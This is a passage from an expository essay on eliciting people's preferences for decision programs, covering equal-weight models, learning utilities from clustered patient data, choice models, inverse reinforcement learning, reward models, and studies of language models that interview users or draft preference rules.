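An algorithm that updates probabilities needs starting probabilities. Chajewska and colleagues could estimate theirs from a database of other women's utilities, but many decisions have no such database. Boutilier and colleagues argue that reasonable starting probabilities are hard to find for a wide range of users, and that bounds are easier to obtain and maintain. But initial bounds also have to be chosen, and they can be wrong. A program that assumes no flight is worth more than $1,200 to anyone will undervalue a flight for a traveller who would pay more to get to her sister's wedding.

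The probabilities may only have to be roughly right. In the three-flight example, C is the best choice whenever the probability of u₁ is between one-third and about 0.71. A program that used 0.4 or 0.7 instead of 0.6 would still recommend C. At 0.8 it would recommend A, at $390 compared with $360 for C. An analyst can work out this range before deciding whether to look for better data.

Both methods also take the structure of the utility function as given. If the true preferences don't fit the assumed factors, the program may stop early and give a guarantee that does not hold.

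### Equal weights

The extreme form of partial elicitation is to ask nothing about the weights. The psychologist Robyn Dawes gave evidence for this approach in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), which was about prediction, such as forecasting students' grades from numerical measures. Earlier research had shown that a linear model with weights fitted to past data predicts better than an expert's intuition. Dawes found that models with equal weights also beat intuition, and he called equal weighting "quite robust".

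A well-known example predicts whether a couple is happy by subtracting the number of times they argue from the number of times they have sex. In *The surprising power of simple predictions*, Harford (2026) reports the results for 42 couples. Of the 30 happy couples, 28 had sex more often than they argued, and all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex. The rule was right for 40 of the 42 couples, without any fitted weights.

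Weights fitted to a sample can reflect chance patterns that don't recur in new cases. Equal weights avoid this problem because they aren't estimated from the sample. *Robustness of equal weights* (Cook, 2013) quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's summary that equal weights are likely to be as accurate for new cases as fitted weights, provided that each predictor has some validity and the analyst puts them all on comparable scales. Someone must still choose the attributes and decide whether higher or lower values of each are better.

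Monat's example of a car buyer shows how equal weighting can succeed by luck. If each of the four attributes counts for a quarter, the Accord scores 7.5, the Saturn about 2.8 and the Cavalier 2.5. The Accord also comes first with the corrected weights, although the Cavalier came first with the weights the buyer originally stated. If the Accord cost $8,000 more than the Cavalier instead of $200, with the Saturn still halfway between, the scores from 0 to 10 would be the same. Equal weighting would still recommend the Accord, but that would be the wrong choice because the buyer's heavy weight on price applied to a range of about $8,000.

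Equal weights also do worse when the attributes conflict. Suppose two standardised attributes have true weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If the attributes have a correlation of 0.5, the equally weighted scores have a correlation of 0.94 with the true scores, but this drops to 0.49 if the attributes have a correlation of −0.8. The measures used to predict grades may well rise and fall together. The price and duration of flights tend to conflict, because nobody considers a flight that is both slower and more expensive than another, and the cheaper flights among the rest tend to be slower. Removing the obviously bad options therefore leaves the program with the choices for which weights matter most.

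Dawes's result should also be applied to utilities with caution because the traveller's preferences provide no later outcome against which to check the weights. A researcher predicting grades can compare the predictions with the grades that students later receive, and learn whether equal weights were good enough. Equal weights are a reasonable default when little is at stake or the weights are unlikely to differ much. A program can start with them and ask questions only where a plausible change in the weights would alter the choice.

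### The next decision

Partial elicitation saves questions by asking only what the current decision requires. On the Lisbon trip, the program only has to establish that the direct flight's utility to the traveller is below 0.9. Suppose she books the same trip again in winter, when passengers miss the connection one time in five and the connecting flight's expected utility drops to 0.8. Her stored answer doesn't show whether the direct flight's utility is above or below 0.8, so the program has to ask again. If it had asked a few more questions the first time and recorded 0.85, it could have recommended the direct flight at once, provided her preferences had not changed.

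The program can keep the old answer as a bound, and the bounds on things she often chooses will gradually tighten. But they will be tight only where past decisions needed them to be, so they may be too loose to help with a new kind of trip. These bounds don't provide much of what a reusable preference knowledge base was supposed to provide.

How much is lost by eliciting only part of a utility function depends on how stable the person's preferences are. Ha and Haddawy think a utility model has to be obtained anew for each problem. If they are right, a complete utility function would soon be out of date, so leaving it incomplete would do little harm. For the hypothetical flight company, asking about internet access only when it could change a recommendation would avoid most of the 500 hours of interviews. But a patient with a chronic illness may face a series of related treatment decisions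 over many years, and might reasonably prefer one long, careful interview to a few new questions at every appointment.

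## Can preferences be learned from data instead?

The patient still has to answer the questions herself, whether in one long interview or several short ones. But other patients have often answered the same questions already, and shops, airlines and websites record what millions of people choose without interviewing them. Preference learning fits a model of preferences to such records. It could spare a new person most of the questions, provided she resembles the people in the records and their choices show what they wanted.

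### Borrowing another patient's utilities

In 1998, two years before the adaptive interviews about prenatal tests, Chajewska and colleagues tried a simpler method on the same decision. They had the utility functions of women from Kuppermann's study and wanted to find one that would lead to good advice for a new patient.

The stored function doesn't have to match hers, as long as it leads to a good choice. They therefore measured the mismatch by utility loss, the expected utility a person forgoes when someone advises her from the wrong function. If u is her true utility function and v is the one the adviser uses, then

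UL(u, v) = EUᵤ(best option under u) − EUᵤ(best option under v)

Both expected utilities come from u, because she is the one who lives with the result.

The choice of a flight to Lisbon shows how this differs from comparing the numbers directly. The connecting flight is worth 0.9 to everybody here, and three people value the direct flight differently:

- A student for whom $400 is nearly as bad as a night at the airport gives it 0.20.
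- The first traveller gives it 0.85.
- The wedding guest gives it 0.95.

The student's utilities are far from the first traveller's, but both should take the connection, so advising either from the other's utilities loses nothing. The wedding guest's utilities are much closer to the first traveller's, but he should fly direct. If he follows advice based on her utilities, he gets 0.90 instead of 0.95, a loss of 0.05. The losses can also be unequal. The student would lose 0.70 by following advice meant for the wedding guest, who would lose only 0.05 by following advice meant for the student. Chajewska and colleagues define the distance between two people as the average of the two losses, which is 0.375 for the student and the wedding guest.

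Their program sorts the stored functions into clusters:

1. Put each woman's utility function in a cluster of its own.
2. Merge the two clusters with the smallest average distance between their members.
3. Repeat until the chosen number of clusters is left.
4. In each cluster, pick as the prototype the function that would cause the other members the smallest total loss if a doctor used it to advise them.

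The program does this separately for each age, since the chance of Down's syndrome affects how much a wrong choice costs.

To match a new patient to a cluster without a full interview, the program builds a decision tree of yes-or-no questions, in which each answer leads to another question or to a cluster. Some questions ask which of two outcomes she prefers, and others are standard gambles with a single fixed probability. At each branch the program picks the question that best separates the clusters. It avoids gambles whose probability is very close to utilities in the database, because a woman with similar utilities would find them hard to answer.

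The database held 70 utility functions, of which 55 were complete, with a value for each of 22 outcomes. The model allowed 18 strategies, such as having one test and following it with another if the result is positive. Only four were best for at least one woman in the database, and they were the same four at every age the researchers tried. The number of women each strategy suited changed with age. A teenager needed at most six questions and a 45-year-old at most five.

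The trees also make medical sense. For teenagers, the most important question is about having no test and then having a child with Down's syndrome. This outcome is so unlikely at that age that only an extreme answer changes the advice. At 45 the risk is much higher, and the tree depends more on how a woman feels about miscarriage and abortion.

To test the method, Chajewska and colleagues built the clusters and trees from some of the women's data and used them to recommend strategies for the rest, averaging the results over 10,000 runs. The utility loss fell steadily as they used data from more women. The loss was higher at age 45 than at ages 15 to 35, probably because bad outcomes are more likely at 45, so a small difference in utilities can change the best strategy. More than four clusters worked better than four, although there were only four strategies to choose from. Women with quite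 different utilities can share a best strategy, and such a mixed group is hard to describe with a tree of only a few questions.

These are promising results from a very small sample. The model covered one disease and two tests, and the "answers" were derived from utilities the women had already given, so the results don't reflect any mistakes women might make when answering the shorter questions. The method also assumes that a new patient comes from the same population as the women in the database. A woman unlike any of them is still assigned to one of the clusters, and her five answers may not reveal that it doesn't fit. The researchers suggested calculating the largest possible loss for anyone with her answers, and asking more questions if it was too large.

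Chajewska and colleagues' method requires complete utility functions to start with. In *Case-Based Preference Elicitation*, Ha, Le and Haddawy propose a scheme, inspired by collaborative filtering, in which the stored preferences can be incomplete too. A new user states a few preferences, the program finds the stored user who seems closest, and that user's preferences fill the gaps until the new user says otherwise. The distance between two people is the chance that they rank a randomly chosen pair of options differently. If one person prefers blues to films and films to basketball, and another prefers basketball to blues and blues to films, they disagree about two of the three pairs, so the distance is 2/3. This measure can be calculated without working out a particular decision. Unlike utility loss, however, it counts a disagreement over two nearly equal options as much as one over a disastrous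 choice.

### Rules that the answers can correct

Data can also correct general assumptions about preferences. The assumptions in an ordinary utility model are fixed, so if additive independence is false for one traveller, collecting more of her answers won't correct the model. In *Modeling User Preferences via Theory Refinement*, Geisler, Ha and Haddawy wanted assumptions that would help with most people and that data could correct for the others.

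They used a neural network, a program that computes its output through layers of weighted links and learns by adjusting the weights. The network takes the price, duration and stopovers of two flights and predicts which one the user prefers. Normally the weights start at random. Geisler and colleagues began instead with three rules, one of which reads:

price₁ < price₂ and duration₁ ≤ duration₂ and stopover₁ ≤ stopover₂ → flight 1 is better

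The other two rules do the same for shorter flights and flights without a stopover. The researchers gave high weights to the links that express these rules and low random weights to all other links. Training could then strengthen, weaken or override the rules.

The test used three simulated users with additive preferences. After 30 comparisons, the network predicted about 84% of new ones correctly. A network without the rules needed 50 to 75 comparisons to do as well. This saving is smaller than it looks because each simulated user had a fixed price for an hour of travel and for a stopover. An analyst who knew this would have needed only two trade-off questions.

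The better reason to use the network is that the analyst's rules may be wrong. Geisler and colleagues scrambled the users' rankings and measured how far each was from the nearest ranking that fitted the rules, again as the chance that the two disagreed about a random pair. At a distance of 0.19, the network with the rules was still right about 85% of the time after 30 comparisons. At 0.36 it was right 76% of the time. At 0.5, where the rules were no guide at all, it lost its head start but still did about as well as the network without them.

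Geisler and colleagues also found a way to collect comparisons with less effort from the user. If she sorts 14 flights into seven she likes and seven she dislikes, the program can infer 7 × 7 = 49 comparisons. The network with the rules reached 89% accuracy from these. It reached 94% from 49 separate comparisons, but she would have had to look at nearly 100 flights to make them. This test also used simulated users, whose preferences never changed.

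Restificar, Haddawy and colleagues (2002), in *Eliciting Utilities by Refining Theories of Monotonicity and Risk*, applied the method to answers from real people. The data came from 27 hospital patients aged 20 to 50, with illnesses such as cancer, heart disease and diabetes. Each had answered 24 questions about how many years in a given state of health were as good as an even chance of a longer or a shorter life. One set of rules said only that more years are better. Another added the patient's attitude to risk, measured by

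PM = (certain years − shorter life)/(longer life − shorter life)

A patient who finds 12 years as good as an even chance of 24 or 4 years has a PM of (12 − 4)/(24 − 4) = 0.4. A PM below 0.5 means she is averse to risk. If her PM is about the same for other gambles, the program can predict that she will value an even chance of 20 years or none at about 8 years.

Restificar and colleagues trained networks on some of each patient's answers and tested them on the rest. Networks with the rules about longer life predicted better than networks without rules in 22 of 23 comparisons, by a fairly lenient statistical test. The rules helped most when there were seven answers or fewer to learn from. The network with the risk rules scored highest, but the researchers tested it only on patients who consistently liked risk, and they may have been easier to predict than the full group used for the other results.

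*Preference Elicitation via Theory Refinement* (Haddawy, Ha and colleagues, 2003), a later paper that brings the two studies together, concludes that even weak and somewhat inaccurate assumptions greatly reduce the data needed. This suggests that a preference knowledge base can be useful even if it is wrong about some people. The finding supports the case for Wellman's domain layer, since its entries were meant as defaults with exceptions.

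### Choices as noisy evidence

Geisler's simulated users always chose the flight they valued more. Real people sometimes choose the other one, so most methods that learn from choices predict a probability. The most common is the logistic choice model:

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B)))

If A and B are equally good, the probability of choosing A is 50%, and it rises towards 100% as A's lead grows. Suppose a flight's utility for the traveller falls by 0.01 per dollar and 0.5 per hour. Ignoring missed connections, the $400 direct flight scores −0.01 × 400 − 0.5 × 3 = −5.5, and the $180 connection scores −0.01 × 180 − 0.5 × 6 = −4.8. The connection leads by 0.7, so she should choose it with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.7), or about 67%.

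In practice a researcher works backwards from the recorded choices to the weights that make them most probable. The ratio of the weights shows how much an hour is worth to her, here 0.5/0.01 = $50. Their absolute size measures how consistently she chooses, which is not what it meant in the utility functions so far. Doubling both weights still values an hour at $50, but it doubles the connection's lead to 1.4 and raises the probability that she chooses it to about 80%. The formula doesn't guarantee that she would rank gambles by their average score, so a model fitted to choices between sure outcomes can still give bad advice about the risk of missing a connection.

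*Preference Elicitation For General Random Utility Models* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2013) treats this formula as one member of a large family. In a random utility model, a person's utility for each option is a fixed part plus random noise, and she picks the option with the highest total at the time. If the noise follows a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the result is the logistic formula. The calculations are harder with other kinds of noise, and were long impractical for models that also describe the people choosing.

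One person rarely makes enough choices to estimate all her weights. A conjoint study might show each respondent a dozen sets of products, which isn't much evidence on ten features. Researchers therefore often assume that people's weights scatter around a population average, and combine that average with each person's own choices. Suppose an hour of travel is worth $50 on average, with a standard deviation of $20 between people, and the traveller's own choices give an estimate of $90, with a standard error of $20. The two sources are equally precise, so the best estimate is halfway between them, at $70. If the standard error were $40, her choices would get only 20² / (20² + 40²) = 20% of the weight, and the estimate would be 50 + 0.2 × (90 − 50) = $58.

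This improves the estimates on average, but it assumes that unusual answers are partly mistakes. Someone who really values an hour at $90 gets advice suited to a more typical traveller until she has made enough choices to outweigh everyone else's.

Another kind of pooling uses what the researcher knows about people. In the model of Azari Soufiani and colleagues, a person's utility for an option is

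u = δ + xBz + noise

Here δ is the option's general appeal, x lists the person's characteristics, z lists the option's, and the matrix B describes how the two interact. In their sushi example, the weight on price might depend on the customer's age. B is the same for everybody, so a new customer doesn't need to answer any questions. But two women of the same age get the same prediction, apart from noise, if x contains only age and sex.

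### What behaviour leaves open

Some methods infer preferences from what people do instead of asking them questions. Reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a high total from a given reward function, which scores actions and their results. Inverse reinforcement learning does the reverse, looking for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. This requires an assumption about how people turn wants into actions, usually either that they act optimally or that they choose each action with a probability proportional to e raised to its value. With two actions, the second assumption gives the logistic formula again.

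The logistic model allows for slips, but people also make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose the traveller books the connecting flight every time. At least two explanations fit:

- She gives the direct flight a utility of 0.85 and knows that passengers miss the connection one time in ten. The connection is worth 0.9 to her, so she is right to book it.
- She gives the direct flight 0.95 but thinks that passengers miss the connection only one time in fifty. She expects 0.98 from the connection and really gets 0.9, so she ought to fly direct.

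A program that learns from her bookings should recommend different flights in the two cases, but it could not determine which case applies even after another hundred bookings.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general the problem is. They split a person into a reward function R, which is what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all her mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner ignores the reward function and produces that behaviour. Unless we assume something about the planner, the observed behaviour can't rule out a reward function under which a program acting on its best guess incurs at least half the greatest possible loss.

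The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together, and find that this doesn't help. Some of the shortest descriptions are absurd:

- The person wants nothing and just behaves as she does.
- She is perfectly rational, and what she wants is to do exactly what she does.
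- She wants the opposite of that, and always does the worst thing by her own standards.

Each of these accounts needs little more than a description of the person's behaviour. A sensible account has to add a great deal, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for wine, and why the effect is larger for chocolate. And if a sensible account exists, so does one of about the same length in which she has the opposite preferences and plans to avoid satisfying them.

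In a poker example from their paper, Alice holds a very strong hand that only one unlikely hand could beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls instead of folding. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she'll win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his manner, that he has the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same action in this hand. Most of us would infer her goal from how she plays when she knows Bob's cards, but only by assuming that she isn't making some other strange mistake then.

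People do manage to work out what others want, despite Armstrong and Mindermann's result. Their answer to this apparently strong objection is that people must share assumptions about what counts as a sensible goal and a normal mistake, and that these didn't come from observation alone. On this view, a program may still be able to infer preferences from behaviour, but somebody has to put those assumptions into it.

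One way to learn preferences from people who make mistakes is to list the possible kinds of mistake in advance. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes a model that allows for false beliefs and a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. It infers these, together with the person's preferences, from the person's movements around a simple grid. A few actions often fit several explanations, but in those cases the model produces much the same range of explanations as human observers do. However, it can only find the kinds of mistake that its designers included.

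Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the mistakes from data too. They simulated twelve kinds of people moving through small mazes with good and bad squares. Some were overconfident, some looked only a few steps ahead, some gave in to nearby temptations, and half also made random errors. A program watched 8,000 demonstrations, inferred what the simulated people wanted, and then planned on their behalf. The scores are percentages of the most reward they could have had:

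| What the program assumed | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| People plan perfectly | 67.0 |
| People make random errors | 79.7 |
| Nothing about their planning, but it knew their true rewards in 7,000 of the mazes | 89.5 |
| People plan nearly perfectly, as a starting point for learning | 86.4 |
| No starting point | 2.6 |

Learning what mistakes people make worked better than assuming the wrong mistakes. But it needed either examples of what people wanted or the assumption that people are roughly competent. Without either, it failed almost completely, as the theory predicts.

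Shah and colleagues are cautious about their own method because its neural network planned poorly. For a simulated person who made no mistakes, an exact planning program scored 98.1, while the network trained with some known rewards scored 86.9. I put less weight on this than they do, since the exact program averaged only 71.9 across all twelve kinds of people.

Asking people questions has the same problem, because an answer is also behaviour. But when two answers conflict, an analyst can at least ask the person which one she stands by, which isn't possible with only a record of past bookings.

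### Reward models

The largest current use of learned preferences is probably training language models. Annotators see two responses to the same request and choose the better one. A neural network called a reward model learns from these choices to score responses, and developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Nobody has to write down what makes a response good, which would be impractical for a knowledge engineer.

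The scores usually come from the logistic formula, which in this form is called the Bradley–Terry model. If response A scores 2 points more than response B, the model predicts that an annotator will choose A 88% of the time. Training penalizes each prediction by −ln P, where P is the probability the model assigned to the annotator's actual choice. Here the penalty is 0.13 if the annotator chooses A and 2.13 if they choose B, so a surprising choice changes the scores much more.

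Annotators often disagree. OpenAI reported in 2022 that the annotators who supplied the training data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Its reward models predicted the choices of these annotators with about 72% accuracy, and the choices of annotators left out of the training with about 70%. The drop is small, but OpenAI had hired both groups for the same job, so the result is weak evidence of how well the scores would suit a different population.

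A single score also doesn't show why annotators disagree. Suppose they choose a short answer over a long one 60% of the time. The model fits a difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, between the two answers' scores. It would fit the same difference whether everyone was nearly indifferent or 60% of people strongly preferred short answers and 40% strongly preferred long ones. Either answer would do if everyone was nearly indifferent, but if people were split, giving everyone the short answer would fail the 40% who wanted the long one, and the developers could do better by asking each user which they prefer.

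The mix of annotators also matters. If 80% of them always prefer short answers and 20% always prefer long ones, a model that always picks the short answer predicts 80% of their choices correctly. If users are evenly divided, the same model is right half the time, and it is always wrong for those who prefer long answers. High average accuracy on the annotators' choices would not reveal this. To detect it, the developers would have to record who made each choice and check the accuracy for each group, including groups they hadn't hired from.

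### Where the costs go

Learning from data reduces the number of questions each new person has to answer, but somebody has to supply the data. At about ten outcomes an hour, the 55 complete utility functions in the prenatal study represent about 120 hours of interviews. Spread over 1,000 later patients, that is about seven minutes each, which is well worth the time if the advice is good. For an operation that a hospital performs a few times a year, interviewing each patient fully would take less time. Records of ordinary choices take much less effort to collect, but far fewer exist for decisions about aneurysms than for choices of cigars.

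The people who provide the data may also be unrepresentative. Chajewska and colleagues excluded 15 of the 70 women in the prenatal database because their answers were incomplete. If those women skipped questions they found upsetting, the clusters describe only women who were willing to answer them. Collecting more data in the same way would not correct this. Old data causes a similar problem, since the utilities of women interviewed in the 1990s may not apply to women offered newer tests.

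The model also becomes harder to check and correct, though how much harder depends on its form. Doctors can read a decision tree and see if its questions make sense. A logistic model with a few attributes has weights that an analyst can convert into dollars per hour. The networks of Restificar and colleagues contain no utility formula, so the analyst has to recover one by giving the network the standard-gamble questions a patient would be asked. A reward model is far larger, and its developers mostly learn which outputs it scores highly by trying it on examples.

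*Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (Campigotto, Battiti and Passerini, 2015) presents a compromise: a program called CLEO that learns a utility function made of weighted logical rules, such as "the journey to the airport and the flight together take under five hours" or "there are fewer than two stopovers". The user compares pairs of options, and CLEO adjusts the weights after each answer. It also penalizes large weights in a way that pushes most of them to zero, leaving only a few rules. It tolerates contradictory answers, and in experiments it recovered from poor early guesses. Somebody still has to supply the attributes from which it builds the rules.

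Rules like these are easier to correct. A traveller who sees the five-hour limit can say that six hours would be fine, and the program can change only that number. With a neural network, she would have to keep comparing flights until its predictions improved, and neither she nor the analyst could easily tell what else had changed.

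## Can language models elicit or supply the missing preferences?

A traveller who wants to change the five-hour limit in her profile would probably say "six hours is fine if I can sleep" rather than open a rule editor. A large language model, a program that learns to write from large amounts of text, can turn that remark into a new rule or ask her what she means. Much of the work described so far goes into translating what people say into a form that a utility program can read, so language models look like an obvious way to reduce it.

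The hypothetical flight company could use a language model for any of four tasks: interviewing travellers, translating what they say into a utility function, drafting the rules that all travellers share, and answering questions in the travellers' place. Success at one task is weak evidence about the others. A model with a good enough command of English to translate a traveller's sentence may still know too little about that traveller to predict what they would pay to avoid a night at the airport.

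### Conducting the interview

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 interview people for five minutes each. Their program prompted GPT-4 to write each question from a description of the topic and the conversation so far. Afterwards GPT-4 used the transcript, instead of a written utility function, to estimate the probability that the person would say yes to each of a set of new cases.

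The 388 participants were each assigned one of three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Some judged examples that GPT-4 made up, and others answered its yes-or-no or open-ended questions. For comparison, another group wrote a paragraph about their preferences. The interviews led to better final predictions than the paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, and people found them no more demanding. Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs on all three subjects, though the bread result could be due to chance. Unprompted descriptions can be incomplete. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk but later accepted one ending in .edu.

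GPT-4 kept no explicit record of what it still had to find out. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, added one in a program called OPEN, which also used GPT-4:

1. GPT-4 lists ten features of news articles that may matter, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them.
2. A separate program draws many possible sets of weights for these features, with more variation for the features that GPT-4 ranked higher.
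3. The program considers every choice between two articles with two features each and picks the one with the highest expected information gain.
4. GPT-4 puts this choice into plain English, with two example articles.
5. The program updates the weights after each answer, using the logistic choice model.

There are 45 ways to choose two features out of ten, and so 45 × 44/2 = 990 possible questions. Information gain measures how much an answer reduces the uncertainty about the weights. This differs from the expected value of information, which counts only improvements in the decision. In the earlier choice among three flights, two utility functions had probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and one question was worth $44. The uncertainty before that question is

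−0.6 × log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 × log₂ 0.4 = 0.97 bits

An answer reduces it to 0.58 bits on average, a gain of 0.39 bits. If flight C were worth $700 under both functions, it would be the best choice either way. An answer would still provide 0.39 bits on average, but it would not help the traveller choose a flight.

About 40 people took each version of the interview and then picked an article from each of 15 pairs from the *New York Times*. OPEN's weights predicted these choices better than GPT-4 did from a transcript of the same questions. OPEN's questions were also more useful than the comparisons GPT-4 came up with itself. When GPT-4 made the predictions, however, its open-ended questions worked far better than an interview restricted to comparisons of either kind.

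Later studies suggest that language models can be competent interviewers. *LLMREI* (2025) compares how well a model and human interviewers find out what a client wants from new software. About half of the model's questions depended strongly on earlier answers, and raters thought it communicated slightly better than the humans. In *When and How to Ask* (2026), a preliminary study, people picked the reply they liked best at several points in a conversation. Early on they mostly preferred questions about attributes to questions about particular items, but no single type of question suited every stage.

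Some models are better at eliciting preferences than others. In a restaurant conversation from *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku began with general questions and soon learned that the user avoided spicy food. The smaller Mistral 7B moved on to specific dishes after one turn and took longer to learn this.

A good conversation may still leave out what a decision requires. Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, tested this with 46 adults. DeepSeek-R1 or DeepSeek-V4 asked each person ten questions about different areas of psychology, followed by three to five more that depended on the answers. The participants then answered 25 questions about dilemmas with no correct answer, and OpenAI's GPT-5 tried to predict what they had said:

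| Basis for the prediction | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5, with no information about the person | 39.2% |
| GPT-5, with the ten main answers | 39.5% |
| GPT-5, with the whole interview | 40.0% |
| GPT-5, with the interviewer's summary | 38.8% |
| The other participants' most common answer, without a model | 40.7% |

An hour of conversation made almost no difference. The 26 people in the second group also answered four fixed follow-up questions, which were about as useful as the adaptive ones (39.4% against 40.2%). With 46 participants, the study was too small to rule out an improvement of up to about three percentage points. The overall result was the same when DeepSeek-V4 Pro made the predictions.

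Su and colleagues then had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, look for the cause. In 85% of the 453 wrong predictions it examined, it found nothing in the transcript that favoured the person's choice over the other options. It also read the transcripts without seeing anyone's answers, and found relevant material for about half of the person-question pairs. The option it would have chosen from that material was right 35% of the time, compared with 48% for the most common answer. A model from the GPT-6 family produced much the same result, so a model better at reading the interviews would probably not have solved the problem.

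The participants had talked about their values, fears and ways of coping, which are relevant to a dilemma but don't settle it, so these results don't show that a model would fail if it asked about the decision itself. Su and colleagues suggest using short scenarios that require the same kind of trade-off as the decision. For a decision under risk, a standard gamble does roughly this, so people would again face the hard questions that a friendly conversation seemed to avoid.

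### From sentences to a formal model

Suppose the traveller writes, "I have to be there by six. I'd rather not change planes, and I'd like to spend less than $250." A language model can turn this into a maximum satisfiability problem, with arriving by six as a hard constraint and the two preferences as soft constraints. A program must satisfy every hard constraint, and then tries to maximise the total weight of the soft constraints it satisfies.

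Suppose a traveller writes that she wants to reach Lisbon by six, avoid changing planes and save money. Two flights arrive in time, a direct one and a cheaper one with a connection. The program recommends the direct flight if avoiding a change has a weight of 3 and price a weight of 2, and the connecting flight if the weights are reversed. Both sets of weights are consistent with what she wrote, because she never said which wish mattered more, so the language model has to ask her or make up the weights.

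*Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (2026) finds that language models are unreliable at solving preference-based problems themselves, but can write the constraints for another program to solve. The quality of the solutions depended on the structure of the problem and the complexity of the preferences. *From Instructions to ODRL Usage Policies* (2025) used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to turn written instructions into formal data-use policies. The most accurate method gave the models guidelines and had them check their own output against rules, but people had to write both.

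It is harder to test whether ordinary people's descriptions contain enough to build a model. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) proposes that students describe the courses they like and a language model then compares timetables for them. In the experiments, however, another language model wrote the descriptions from a known utility function. Real students might leave out details that the comparisons depend on.

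*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) describes a more complete system for choosing investments. It stores a set of possible weights, as OPEN does, along with explicit rules. When a client writes "I love volatility", Claude Opus 4.7 scores how strongly the remark bears on each preference dimension. The program then gives more probability to weights that fit those scores, as it would after an ordinary comparison. A survey of investors supplies the starting assumptions, for example that people who own cryptocurrency tend to accept more risk. Each assumption appears as one English sentence, which a developer can accept, edit or drop before it affects anybody.

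Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE on five imaginary clients, played by Claude Sonnet 5, who had to choose among 75 portfolios. After one question, GUIDE's average regret was 0.278, compared with 0.678 for OPEN. After five questions, GUIDE's was 0.038, more than 90% below OPEN's. A version of GUIDE limited to comparisons started equally well, so most of the early advantage came from the survey data and the search for relevant attributes. That version also ended with lower regret for two clients, because the full system's later questions sometimes made a good model worse.

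Two features of the test favour GUIDE. OPEN ran on GPT-5.4 mini, so the comparison mixes the effects of a better design and a different language model. Each client's true utility was also a weighted sum, the basic form GUIDE assumes, so the test couldn't show what happens when a person's preferences don't fit this form or when she doesn't know what she wants. Tiwari and colleagues list experiments with people as future work.

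### Drafting the shared rules

The company also needs attributes, levels and defaults that apply to travellers in general. A language model can draw on the great deal that people have written about travel. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) reviews research on ontologies, which are formal descriptions of the kinds of things in a field and how they relate. That research found that language models write worse ontologies than experts do, but can do better than novices. The models also failed to organise well-structured nonsense, which suggests they depend on people having already described the field.

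*Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (2025) reports one of the best results. A model decided which concepts were required and achieved an F1 score of 0.97, compared with 0.68 for the human benchmark. A high F1 score means that a classifier finds most of the right items and rarely includes wrong ones. When the original annotators reviewed the 16 cases where the model disagreed with their agreed answers, they found real oversights in their own answers. But they also read the model's reasoning, which may have swayed them, and reviewing only disagreements can't reveal mistakes that the model and the annotators both made.

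Experts also accepted most of the rules that a model drafted in *What Should an LLM Know?* (2026), which deals with software configuration. Of the 61 rules, they judged 47 valid, changed eight, rejected one and were unsure about five. When two experts reviewed the same draft for one system, one ended up with eight rules and the other with six, but both sets worked equally well. Wrong defaults about travellers' preferences are harder to catch than mistakes in software rules, so the company would depend more on the reviewers.

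In *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (2026), language models drafted ontologies for a protein database for less than a dollar each. Three of these drafts overlapped little with the ontology that human curators had built. For the rules about which kinds of things can be related, the Jaccard similarity (shared entries divided by all distinct entries in the two lists) was only 0.21 to 0.22. It was 0.93 when the drafts were compared with an ontology derived automatically from the data, so the models had mostly restated a summary of the data. The drafts also added 73, 759 and 77 rules that forbid two categories from overlapping, and someone would have to decide which of these to keep.

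Letting a model overrule existing knowledge can make a system less accurate. *Plant Memory* (2026) describes a system that extracts equipment failures from maintenance records. When the researchers let the open model gpt-oss-120b override their handwritten rules, diagnostic accuracy fell from 82.1% to 75.0%. The model often took the label "preventive" literally and classified real failures as planned work. It was more useful where the rules gave no answer. There, it correctly filled in eight actions and five symptoms and made two mistakes in each group. The researchers therefore kept it as a second reader. They used artificial records and tested only one model, and the rules might do less well on unfamiliar text from a real plant.

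### Answering in the person's place

If a model could predict what people would say, the company could skip the interviews. According to *Agentic Economic Modeling* (2025), a conjoint study of one product typically needs hundreds of respondents, thousands of dollars and several weeks.

Language models are best at estimating average preferences. *Valuing Time in Silicon* (2025) shows how to measure the value a language model puts on travel time. Researchers present the language model with every combination of times and costs, fit a statistical model to its choices, and compare the result with human values. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) cites research by Yan and colleagues that found a strong match between model and human values. But a model that correctly puts the average value of an hour at $50 would still give poor advice to a traveller who values it at $90.

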